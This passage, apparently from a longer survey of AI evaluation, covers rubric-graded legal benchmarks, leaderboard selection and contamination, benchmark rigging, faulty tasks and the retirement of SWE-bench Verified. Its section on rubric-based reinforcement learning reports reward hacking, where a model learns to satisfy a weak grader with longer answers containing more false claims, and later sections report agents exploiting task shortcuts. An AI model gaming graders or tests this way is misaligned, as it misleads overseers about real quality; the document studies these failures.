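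Liu and colleagues report gains in all 12 combinations of model family and type of input (text, images or audio), ranging from 1.4 to 10.9 percentage points and averaging 5.8. The evidence for the repairs is better than the evidence for the explanations, because the agent may test an explanation on the same cases that suggested it. A wrong explanation is a poor guide to whether the repair will work on a different kind of input, though this may not matter to a developer who only wants a better system.

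Developers who retrain a model to fix its faults also have to keep the benchmark's questions out of the training data. *From Evaluation to Evolution* (2026) describes a way to do this for image-editing models. An AI agent studies the failed and successful edits in a weak category, then passes on only general notes, while the failed test images stay in the diagnostic report. If a model fails at replacing backgrounds, for example, the notes describe the training examples needed, which are pictures with a clearly visible product and an instruction to preserve it.

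### Scoring a long answer with a rubric

GLUE's diagnostic set and CheckList work because each item has one right answer. Legal advice may run to several pages and be right in some places and wrong in others, so graders mark it with a rubric. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LexRubric*, give each criterion between −10 and 10 points. Criteria with negative points describe faults. The score is:

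score = (points for criteria met − penalties for faults) / (total positive points available)

One of their questions is about a car that three creditors claim. The owner first mortgaged it to B, who registered the mortgage, and then handed it to C as security for another debt. D, a repair shop, is holding the car because of an unpaid bill. Under Chinese law D is paid first, then B, then C. The table shows a simplified rubric for this question, with invented weights, and the results of two imaginary systems.

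| Criterion | Points | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gives the order D, B, C** | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Explains why D comes first** | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| **Explains why B comes before C** | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| **Cites the law on repair shops' claims** | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| **Cites the law on mortgages and pledges** | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| **Advises checking the registration records** | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| **Advises the owner to seize the car without paying** | −10 | 0 | −10 |
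| **Total** | 40 available | 26 (65%) | 26 (65%) |

X reaches the right conclusion but cites no law, so its developers might connect it to a database of statutes. This wouldn't help Y, which cites the law correctly but then gives advice that could get a client into serious trouble. Y's developers need to work on how it handles risky requests. Until that improves, a client would be better off with X.

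The tie depends on the size of the penalty. With a penalty of 5 points, Y would lead by 78% to 65%, and with a penalty of 15 it would trail with 53%. Experts can reasonably disagree about the right penalty, but the list of failed criteria would be the same.

### LexRubric

LexRubric contains 649 questions about Chinese law: 473 requests for advice, mostly selected from more than 50,000 real enquiries, and 176 exam questions. Lawyers and doctoral students who had passed China's national legal qualification exam wrote model answers and then 12,337 criteria, about 19 per question. Three of them worked on each question independently before the team combined their criteria into one list. Each criterion tests a single requirement and belongs to one of six dimensions: legal accuracy, reasoning, completeness, clarity, compliance with the task, and ethics and safety. The annotation cost about $154,000.

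To find badly written rubrics, Chen and colleagues had a small, a medium and a large model from the same family answer each question, and flagged questions on which the larger models did not score higher. They repaired the flagged rubrics and dropped the questions that still failed to separate good answers from bad. This probably removed many vague criteria, but it may also have removed questions on which a larger model really does worse, and those questions would be especially useful to the model's developers.

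An AI model, Qwen3.6-27B, grades each criterion yes or no. Chen and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of three legal experts on 50 questions, using answers from six systems. The model and an expert agreed on 79% of criteria, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.589 on a scale where 1 is perfect. At 79% agreement, the grader and an expert would disagree about four of the 19 criteria in a typical answer, so a developer can't rely much on its verdicts for any single answer. The rankings were more reliable. The AI grader put 90% of the pairs of systems in the same order as the experts did, and three other AI graders ranked all 18 systems in nearly the same order.

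Two models at the top of the ranking are nearly tied, like the imaginary X and Y. Kimi K2.6 scored 75.21% overall and Qwen3.6-Max-Preview scored 75.12%, a difference well within the margin of error. But on ethics and safety, Kimi scored 43% and Qwen 60%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest ethics and safety score, 73%, but ranked sixth overall. Only 500 of the 12,337 criteria cover ethics and safety, so these scores are less certain than the overall ones.

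GPT-5.2 scored 86% on clarity but 38% on legal accuracy, so its answers were well organised even when they got Chinese law wrong. Someone without legal training could easily trust them too much.

Chen and colleagues hope developers will use these breakdowns to fix weaknesses. They call the benchmark an "auxiliary evaluation resource", not a replacement for legal expertise, and warn that a high score does not show that a model is safe to use without supervision.

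### PLawBench

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the awkward parts of a lawyer's job in *PLawBench*. Its 850 questions, also on Chinese law, come with about 12,500 criteria. The 39 legal experts they recruited spent an average of three hours on each question, and professors at two universities checked a random fifth of the cases.

In 60 of the questions, a client tells a confused story and leaves out important facts, and the model earns points by asking about them. Asking whether a particular person signed an IOU may be worth three points if the case depends on it, while a question about a minor detail is worth one. The model loses points for bad advice, and if it suggests backdating a contract, it loses everything it has earned on that question.

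For another 750 questions, the model has to analyze a case, and on some of them it gets credit for reasoning only if the steps come in the right order. In a copyright dispute, for example, it has to establish that a picture is protected before it discusses whether anyone copied it. The best models scored roughly 6 to 8 points lower on reasoning when the order mattered. For the last 40 questions, the model has to write court documents.

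To choose an AI grader, Shi and colleagues had three experts mark answers to at least a tenth of the questions, then compared three AI models' scores with the experts'. They chose Gemini 3 Pro, whose scores correlated with the experts' at 0.72 to 0.86, depending on the task. GPT-5.1's correlations were about as high on case analysis and drafting, but only 0.47 on client consultations. A grader can evidently be reliable on one kind of legal work and poor on another, so developers have to check it on each.

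The two benchmarks point to several faults that developers could work on. The last column of the table lists possible repairs, which neither team has tested.

| Weakness | Evidence | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| **Omits relevant laws or cites repealed ones** | On PLawBench no model scored above 54% for citing statutes, but 23 of 24 scored above 75% on the facts | Let the model search current law |
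| **Drafts whatever lawsuit the client asks for** | 23 of 24 models did worse on plaintiffs' documents than on defendants' | Train it to check whether the client has a right to sue, and in which court |
| **Handles exams better than clients** | On LexRubric, Kimi K2.6 scored 82% on exam questions and 73% on requests for advice | Train it on real enquiries |

The diagnosis in the second row is the least certain. Shi and colleagues blame a lack of legal judgement, because models followed the instructions of clients who had no right to sue. But a plaintiff's document may also be harder to write. Their error tables show which mistakes each model made but not how often, so a developer can't tell which fault to tackle first.

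### Rubrics compared with lawyers' preferences

A failed criterion is worth fixing only if the criteria capture what makes legal work good. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *JudgmentBench* with 51 practising lawyers and 30 tasks typical of large American law firms. They instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write excellent, good and intermediate answers. For some tasks, a lawyer scored the answers against a rubric that other lawyers had written. For the rest, the lawyer picked the better of two answers shown side by side.

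The side-by-side method recovered the intended order far better than rubric scoring. When Yang and colleagues pooled the judgements on each task, the correlation between the lawyers' order and the intended one averaged 0.91 for side-by-side choices and 0.15 for rubrics. The comparisons were also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes against 4.7. Pooling mattered because single side-by-side choices were only slightly reliable. A lawyer who compared two answers picked the intended winner 67% of the time, while rubric scores favoured it 54% of the time, barely above chance.

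The rubrics did badly partly because about three quarters of the criteria gave the same points to answers of different quality. But the lawyers may have been responding partly to length, since the better answer was longer in 99% of the pairs. Yang and colleagues had the model rewrite the weaker answers to be longer than the excellent ones, then showed the new pairs to some of the same lawyers. The excellent answers won 70% of these comparisons before the change and 44% afterwards. The team estimates that about two thirds of the original preference was associated with length. This may be bias, but longer legal answers may also cover more exceptions, and the experiment can't separate the two.

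Yang and colleagues also defined quality by the instructions they gave the model, and a different set of rubrics might have done better. Even so, their results are a good reason to use both methods for different jobs. If a company needs to know which of two versions lawyers prefer, it should show them both. But it needs criteria to find out what was wrong with the losing answer, because a preference doesn't reveal that.

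### Whether repairs carry over to other tests

Gupta, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, tested whether diagnosing a model's weaknesses with rubrics leads to better training. They started with 20,443 rubric criteria for questions about law and finance. An AI model described the skill each criterion required, such as applying an exception in a statute. The method then grouped similar skills, found the groups in which a given model failed most often, and produced about 1,000 training examples aimed at those weaknesses. Gupta and colleagues trained four small models this way and, for comparison, on equal amounts of data from two other sources. One set came from randomly chosen questions in the same field, and the other targeted whole questions that the model had answered badly.

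They then tested the models on 13 other benchmarks, with formats such as multiple choice that were very different from the original long answers. Training on weak skills gave the best average in seven of the eight combinations of model and field. The gains were largest for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which averaged 42.5% in finance after training on weak skills, compared with 36.6% after random training and 36.0% after training on weak questions. In law, the averages were 51.0%, 46.9% and 48.2%, respectively.

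Other gains were tiny, and some came with losses on individual benchmarks. Qwen3-8B had its best finance average after the targeted training, but on FinanceBench, which asks questions about company filings, it scored 12.7%, against 21.8% after random training. Gupta and colleagues compared the three kinds of training only with one another and did not report the models' scores before training. Their results show that rubrics help to choose training data, but not how much the models improved overall.

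*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) compares a model before and after a repair. The developers traced a weakness in mathematics and changed which examples the model trained on, while keeping the amount of training the same. They then measured the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 128 attempts. On AIME, an American school competition, this share rose from 6.67% to 26.67% on the 2025 edition and from zero to 26.67% on the 2026 edition, while general performance hardly changed. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the gains are six and eight problems. The rise on both editions is still a good sign that the repair was not specific to one set of questions.

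The same paper warns against diagnosing a model from the name of the benchmark it fails. In one case the name suggested that the model lacked an ability, but the fault was in how the developers had set up its training objective, so more examples of the skill would not have helped.

### Training on the rubric itself

Developers can also skip the diagnosis and use the rubric score directly as a reward in reinforcement learning, where a model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. This works well in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the result. Rubrics extend it to questions without a single right answer. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), an AI model uses a reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question, and labels each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.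 Yang and colleagues doubt that this will work as well in law, where experts dispute the reference answers.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to a rubric when a model is trained to score well on it. The researchers trained a small model on medical and scientific questions, once with a weak AI grader and once with a strong one. Three leading models that were not used in the training then checked each grader's verdicts.

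With the weak grader, the reward kept rising, but the improvement measured by the three checkers was much smaller. Early in the medical training, all three rejected 39% of the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met, and by the end they rejected 65%. The model's score on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, peaked and then lost a quarter of its gain. With the strong grader, the rejection rate stayed between 15% and 21%, and the HealthBench score was still rising when training ended.

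About a third of the wrongly credited criteria combined several requirements, and the answer met only one of them. This supports LexRubric's rule that each criterion should test a single thing.

Some problems remained even with a better grader. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three checkers to compare the medical model's answers before and after training with the strong grader. The checkers preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained about one point for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.9 for conciseness.

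The scoring criteria are the likely cause. About 90% of the points were for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% were for avoiding errors and other faults. A model could therefore earn most of the points by writing more. As training went on, the answers grew longer and contained more false claims.

The verdicts without a rubric also came from AI models, which marked the longer answers down heavily. The lawyers in JudgmentBench tended to favour length, so human doctors might have been kinder to the trained model, though they would be less likely to forgive the extra false claims.

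It is unclear how well such training carries over to other fields. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) describes a version that uses fewer resources, in which the model grades its own answers. This method improved the model's performance on hard tasks, but its developers tested it only on HealthBench.

Researchers have proposed several ways to make a rubric harder to exploit:

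- *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the model never trains on exactly the same rubric twice.
- *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in the rubric and repairs them before training starts.
- Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding more criteria that penalise errors, though they have not tested this. They also found a warning sign that needs no outside grader. It compares how readily the model produces good answers with and without the rubric in front of it. When that gap stops closing, further training is probably no longer improving the answers.

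None of these makes the rubric an independent test again. After training, a high score on the same criteria mainly shows that the training worked as intended. To find out whether the answers are better, developers need other questions and preferably a different grading method. Shi and colleagues plan to use PLawBench to train models. Replacing it with a benchmark of the same size would take about 2,550 hours of expert work, at three hours per question.

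## How a rising score stops meaning a better system

Developers who train a model on a benchmark's own rubric know that the model's score is no longer an independent check. Scores can also become misleading less openly, when a developer publishes the best of many attempts, test answers end up in training data, or a question is so badly made that correct answers are marked wrong. Some of these problems change every score by about the same amount, which misleads buyers but leaves the ranking intact. Others help some systems more than others, which makes the ranking wrong too.

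### The best of many attempts

Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions of a system, each with a true score of 70. On a 500-item test, chance typically moves each result up or down by about 2 points, so the highest of the ten is likely to be about 73. (The expected maximum of ten draws from a normal distribution is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and 1.54 × 2 is about 3.) A developer who publishes only the best result therefore overstates the system's score by about 3 points. With a hundred versions, the overstatement would be about 5 points.

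If all developers tried ten versions, every score would be about 3 points too high and the ranking would hardly change. The ranking changes when some developers try more versions than others. Suppose a rival has a better system, with a true score of 72, and tests it once. The best of the ten weaker versions will still score higher about two times in three.

Developers can raise their score more by learning from all their earlier results than by picking the luckiest one. A program that guesses at random on a test of 500 yes-or-no questions will score about 50%, sometimes a little more or less. If a developer submits 500 sheets of random answers, keeps those that scored above 50% and lets them vote on each question, the combined sheet will score about 71%. On fresh questions, the combined sheet would score about 50%, because the developer has learned only about this test's answers, not about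 the subject.

Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed a defence against this in *The Ladder* (2015). The organiser keeps the answers and compares each new submission's score with the developer's best published score. If the new score is higher by more than a fixed step, the organiser publishes it, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise the developer sees the old score again. Nearly all of the 500 random sheets would then return the same number, so the developer could not tell which ones to keep. Blum and Hardt proved that the error in the best published score grows only with the cube root of the logarithm of the number of submissions. On an ordinary leaderboard, it can grow with the square root of the number of submissions.

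The drawback of the Ladder is that its step has to be larger than the noise. For the ten equal versions, a step of 6 points would keep luck from raising the published score about nine times in ten, but the organiser would also usually miss a real gain of 3 points. A larger test reduces the problem. With 10,000 items, the random error is under half a point, so a step of 1.5 points would be enough. The Ladder also works only if the organiser holds the answers, but developers run many of the most quoted language-model tests on their own computers, as often as they like, and choose which results to publish.

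*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Shivalika Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes uneven selection on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by having visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site has no answer key to leak, but the paper found that a few large companies had tested many private versions there before a release and could publish only the best. It counted 27 from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 models. To show how much scores can vary by chance, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, which a company can use to train models that voters like, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received less than a third.

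The platform replied that its policy on testing before release had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit more models, and that it made no sense to list scores for models nobody could use. It also disputed some of the figures. The reply addresses the charge of secrecy better than the statistical objection, since a company that can build 27 versions gains more from the same rule than a company that can build one.

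An advantage that came from luck fades as new votes after the model's release pull the inflated score back down. A version that visitors really do prefer keeps its lead, although they may prefer it for the tone or length of its answers. Two versions of a model can rank far apart. For example, an experimental Llama 4 model tuned for conversation reached second place in April 2025, while the version that Meta released came 32nd.

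### Leaked answers and uneven practice

Contamination is hard to avoid when models learn from much of the public internet. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng et al., 2025) cites a check on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 school and professional subjects. Researchers hid one wrong option in each question and asked GPT-4 to fill it in, and it reproduced the hidden option 57% of the time. A knowledgeable model can work out a right answer, but it could hardly guess the exact wording of a wrong one so often unless it had seen the question before.

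The damage to the ranking depends on how unevenly the test questions leaked to different models. If every model had trained on the same questions, their scores would be too high, but their order might stay the same. Outsiders usually can't check which models trained on which questions, because the leading companies keep their training data secret.

A model can also score higher on a test by practising its type of question, without seeing any of the test's own items. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, by Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), measures this effect. They do not regard such practice as cheating, since developers have good reasons to prepare a model for the tasks people will give it. But from late 2023, developers began to mix question-and-answer material into the earliest stage of training, or to choose training text by its effect on benchmark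 scores, and some did much more of this than others.

They tested 56 language models on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. Since models trained with more computation score higher, they fitted this equation to separate the two effects:

accuracy = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here C is the amount of computation used in training, c is the point at which models start to do better than chance, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computation.

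The newer models led by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then gave all 56 models the same extra training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematical problems for GSM8K. Both leads shrank to half a point, which is indistinguishable from zero. The older models gained much more from the extra training than the newer ones, which gained little, as if they had already been trained this way.

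To check this explanation, the researchers deliberately created the same kind of lead. They gave the extra training to some of the older models and compared them with copies that hadn't received it, then gave it to both groups.

| Comparison | Test | Lead at first | Lead after equal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Newer models against older ones** | MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 |
| **Newer models against older ones** | GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 |
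| **Older models with practice against copies without** | MMLU | 8.6 points | 0.6 |
| **Older models with practice against copies without** | GSM8K | 22.3 points | 0.6 |

Another experiment helps to separate practice from memorised answers. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models had no lead when researchers scored each model by which answer it gave the highest probability as a continuation of the question. The lead appeared when the researchers put the same questions in MMLU's format, with all four options listed. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats, so the newer models were probably better at the multiple-choice format itself.

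This is strong evidence that uneven practice can produce a false ranking, at least among models of that period, the largest of which had 70 billion parameters. The practice still helps somebody who needs a model to answer multiple-choice questions, but the resulting lead shouldn't be taken as a sign of broader knowledge or a better design. Giving all the models equal extra training corrects the comparison, but outsiders can do this only with models whose developers allow further training.

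### Rigging a combined ranking

Many leaderboards combine dozens of tests into one ranking, and a developer who wants first place may not need to train on all of them. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many are enough, using social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting. It treats each test as a voter who ranks the models, and training on a test as bribing that voter to put one model first. The number of tests a developer must train on depends on how the leaderboard combines the rankings.

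Suppose eleven models take five tests. The leader scores 80 on every test, nine others score 75, and the model that the developer wants to promote scores 70. If the leaderboard ranks models by average score, the developer can move that model into first place by training it on two of the tests. Perfect scores on those two would raise its average to 82.

Some leaderboards use the mean win rate instead. On each test, a model's win rate is the share of models, including itself, whose scores it equals or beats. The leader starts with 11 out of 11 on every test and the promoted model with 1 out of 11. After training on four tests, the promoted model averages 9 out of 11, but the leader averages 10.2. To take first place, the developer has to train on all five, because the promoted model stays last on any test left out.

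Gordienko and colleagues repeated the calculation on real scores, taking each model in turn as the one to move to first place. The table shows how many tests a typical model would have to train on to get there.

| Rule for combining scores | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| **Average score** | 16 | 13 |
| **Median score** | 23 | 12 |
| **Majority of head-to-head comparisons** | 29 | 12 |
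| **Mean win rate** | 44.5 | 22 |

Strong models need to train on far fewer tests. On the MMLU leaderboard, 14% of models could have reached first place by training on five subjects or fewer when ranked by average score, compared with 5% when ranked by mean win rate. These figures overstate how easy rigging is, because Gordienko and colleagues assume that training on a test always produces a perfect score and never harms the model elsewhere. They prove that finding the smallest set of tests is computationally intractable in the worst case under mean win rate, but this offers little protection in practice, since ordinary optimisation software solved the problem for both leaderboards.

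Under the mean win rate, adding a model can change the order of those already on the list, as Hardt warned. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) ranked 15 models on MMLU's world history questions by combining their ranks for accuracy, speed and brevity, which is equivalent to using the mean win rate. Claude 3 Opus was third and GPT-3.5 fifth. They then added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15 but faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5. Claude 3 Opus lost a place for speed and dropped below GPT-3.5, although neither model had changed. Similar reversals occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects. Partly for this reason, Stanford's HELM project, which had used mean win rates, chose average scores for a 2025 leaderboard. But average scores are easier to rig, so maintainers have to accept one weakness or the other.

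### Faulty questions

Faulty tasks can make scores misleading even if nobody selects results or trains on the test. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, had an AI agent inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent flagged 25.7% of the tasks for major faults, serious enough to make a task unsolvable or its grading wrong, and another 15.1% for lesser faults.

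Some faults were in the instructions, which might not specify how to sort a set of records even though the grading program accepts only one order. Others were in the computer environment, such as a missing program that the model was instructed to use. Others were in the grading, such as a check that fails a correct answer because it lacks a blank line at the end.

Domain benchmarks did worse than average, with major faults in 41.5% of medical tasks and 38.4% of professional tasks, compared with 13.2% of mathematics tasks and 14.1% of coding tasks. A mathematical problem often has a single number as its answer, while a professional task depends on context that an expert may not think to write down.

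People checked 56 of the major faults the agent reported. They fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%. If that rate applied to all the benchmarks, the true share of tasks with major faults would be closer to a fifth than a quarter. The agent also identified 14 of the 21 faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a test of work at a computer's command line, had independently found and repaired.

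Faults that make correct answers fail lower every model's score, but not equally, so they can also change the ranking. When Wang and colleagues removed the tasks the agent had flagged, average scores rose by nearly 10% on both Terminal-Bench 2 and SWE-bench Verified, and some models changed rank. Part of the rise could come from the agent mistaking hard tasks for faulty ones, since removing hard tasks also raises the average. Wang and colleagues tested for this and concluded that the agent was not simply flagging the tasks that models failed.

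Other faults raise scores by letting a system earn credit without doing the task. Koyejo lists this among the reasons to distrust the level of AI agents' scores. Wang and colleagues cite a study of the original SWE-bench in which the bug report already contained the solution in 32.7% of the apparent successes. Such faults can also change the ranking, since some agents are better than others at finding the shortcut, or more likely to use it.

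Checking benchmarks for faults has become cheap. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to audit 50 complex bioinformatics tasks for less than $15. The models make mistakes too, so experts still have to confirm what they find, but they can start with the tasks the models flagged.

### The life of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified ran into most of these problems within eighteen months. It grew out of SWE-bench, a benchmark published in 2023 and built from GitHub, a website where programmers share and discuss code. Each problem starts with a report of a bug or missing feature in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code as it stood before a human programmer fixed it, and has to write its own fix. A grading program then runs tests that the model was not given. Some failed before the human fix and should now pass, while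 others already passed and should still pass.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the company wanted a cleaner version of SWE-bench because many of the problems were impossible to solve fairly. The scores therefore understated models' abilities, which is dangerous in a test meant to warn of growing abilities. In one problem, a user reported that a setting called "copy" had no effect. To pass, a model had to make the software issue a warning in the exact words that the project's programmers agreed on in a later discussion.

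OpenAI hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 problems, with three people checking each. It dropped a problem if any of the three found a serious fault, which removed 68.3% of them, and kept 500 of the rest. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original test to 33.2% on the new one. To check whether the new test was simply easier, OpenAI compared problems of similar difficulty and found that scores had risen within each group.

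The company also gave two warnings in 2024 that proved correct. One was that models had probably seen the problems in training, since the projects are public. The other was that scores depend on the software around the model, which determines what tools it can use and how it searches the code. On an easier subset of the original test, GPT-4 had scored 2.7% with one set-up and 28.3% with another. The research institute Epoch AI runs its own tests of models, and its *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores rose significantly in February 2026 after the institute improved its set-up and allowed models to process more text. A score therefore reflects both the model and its tools, and comparing scores from different set-ups can rank models wrongly.

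The best published scores passed 70% in 2025, then rose more slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. To find out whether the remaining failures were the models' fault, OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the hidden tests required details that a correct solution did not need. For example, the tests for one problem required a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention. One description covered a single bug, but the tests checked fixes for three because the human programmer had fixed all three at once.

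The 59.4% is the share of faulty problems among those o3 found hard, not in the whole test. Those faulty problems number about 82 out of 500. A model that solved all the others would score 83.6%, so a record of 80.9% left almost no room for honest improvement.

However, METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found few grading errors when it asked the people who maintain some of these projects to review AI-written fixes that had failed the tests. The fixes covered 27 problems, and the tests had failed a valid solution on only one of them. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's audit, because an attempt can be wrong even when the problem's tests are unfair. But it suggests that correcting the tests would have raised the models' scores by less than the number of faulty problems implies.

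Worse, OpenAI also found that models could pass some of the unfair tests. Its GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description did not ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software might have introduced such a parameter, and the model added one. The unfair tests had become a measure of how well a model remembered the project's history. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the record had risen in the previous six months.

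To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or details of the description for some problems. Google's model recited a fix down to the line numbers when given only the problem's ID. OpenAI did not publish what share of the problems each model remembered, and a model that recalls a fix under questioning might not use it in an ordinary test. The results make the level of the scores untrustworthy but don't show which models gained most from contamination, so nobody can correct the ranking.

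These findings led OpenAI to drop the test and urge other developers to do the same. Epoch AI, which had earlier estimated that 5–10% of the problems were faulty, now labels the test "Flawed". Epoch AI still runs 484 of the problems, with no internet access and with each project's later history deleted, so that a model can't look up the human fix.

OpenAI has also withdrawn its recommendation of the replacement, SWE-Bench Pro. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that about 30% of these problems are broken. AI agents under human supervision judged 200 problems broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken. A model that failed every broken problem could score at most about 70%, so at least about ten points of the record came from problems that OpenAI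 considers broken. Some of these have tests so incomplete that an unfinished solution passes.

### Whether a maintainer would accept the code

Even flawless tests can only check whether code works. Maintainers also reject code that is hard to read, ignores the project's conventions or breaks something that no test covers. To measure the difference on SWE-bench Verified, METR asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 AI-written fixes, nearly all of which had passed the tests, and 47 human fixes that the projects had accepted years before. The reviewers did not know whether a person or an AI model had written each fix. They would have accepted only 68% of the human fixes, so METR measured the models against that rate instead of 100%.

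Even so, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed the tests. On average, the share of problems for which a model produced an acceptable fix was 24 percentage points lower than its test score. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the share of fixes that maintainers would accept barely changed, mostly because the additional fixes were poorly written. GPT-5 had noticeably more trouble with code quality than the Anthropic models, so judging fixes by whether maintainers would accept them can change models' rankings as well as their scores.

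The models METR tested date from 2024 and 2025 and had one attempt at each problem, while a human programmer can revise a fix after a maintainer complains. METR therefore does not conclude that the models were unable to write acceptable code, but it warns against taking a score of 60% to mean that a model can resolve 60% of real problems.

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark around the maintainers' standard. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. The maintainers also wrote the criteria for accepting a solution and marked some as blockers, which a solution must meet to be accepted. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

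Some of the checks address the faults in SWE-bench directly. Before the tests run, an AI model adapts them to the names that the solution uses, so a solution would not fail just because it called a function something other than "get_annotation". If the solution includes its own tests, they have to fail on the original code, which shows that they detect the problem. Other checks limit how many files a solution may change.

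One task asks for a new function that prints every warning in a program. For warnings that run over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the rest the old way. A user would see the same text, so an ordinary test would pass. But if a programmer later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of these warnings would go there, and the maintainer had made this a reason to reject the code.

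Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, released in October 2026, draws on more projects and includes security repairs and work to make programs faster. The maintainers' solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines than in version 1.1. The table shows how six models scored on both versions.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 5.5** | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 53.3% | 42.8% |
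| **SWE-2** | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| **Grok 4.7** | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| **Gemini 4 Argon** | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| **Muse Wonder 1.0** | 47.0% | 24.3% |

The gap between the best and worst of the six models grew from under 8 points to almost 22, so version 2.0 distinguishes them better. Five of the models kept their relative order, while SWE-2 fell from third place to last. It may have been better prepared for the earlier kind of task, or it may cope badly with larger changes, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell which. They also don't show how much the models differ in real usefulness, because a single blocker gives a nearly acceptable solution a score of zero.

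Maintainer approval is also a less stable standard than it sounds, since METR's reviewers rejected nearly a third of the human fixes that their own projects had accepted. FrontierCode grades each solution against criteria that one project's maintainers wrote, and AI models judge some of those criteria. Lu and colleagues tried to reduce grading errors by having each author test the grading, first with a deliberately bad solution that might pass and then with a good but unusual one that might fail. They report 81% fewer false passes than on SWE-Bench Pro.

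Outsiders can't easily confirm that figure because Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination. Independent engineers therefore can't examine them the way OpenAI's reviewers examined SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* takes its scores from Cognition's own data and labels the benchmark "Not enough info".

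## What it means to call a benchmark solved

By early 2026, the record on SWE-bench Verified was close to the highest score a model could legitimately reach, although the record-holder still failed about a fifth of the problems. Whether such a benchmark is solved depends on the definition. "Solved" can mean that a system has beaten a human baseline, that scores are near the highest attainable, that the top systems score too close together to tell apart, or that AI has mastered the underlying task.

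### Four claims behind one word

Suppose that junior lawyers taking the test of 200 contract clauses agree with the experienced lawyers' verdicts on 85% of them. A system that scores 88% has beaten the junior lawyers' baseline, but other experienced lawyers might score 92%.

A system that makes no mistakes will usually score below 100, because the answer key contains mistakes. If the experienced lawyers marked 12 of the 200 clauses wrongly, a perfect reviewer would score 94. A system that scored 97 would have to agree with some of the lawyers' mistakes.

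Three rival systems might score 88, 87 and 86.5. Only three clauses separate the best from the worst, which is too small a difference to rank them. The systems could also tie near 40 if they all failed on the same difficult clauses, so a tie among the best systems does not imply that they are near the ceiling.

Mastery is a claim about legal work, while the other three are claims about the test. A system that has mastered contract review would also do well on kinds of contract that the 200 clauses don't cover. People often announce one of the first three and let readers infer mastery.

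### MNIST

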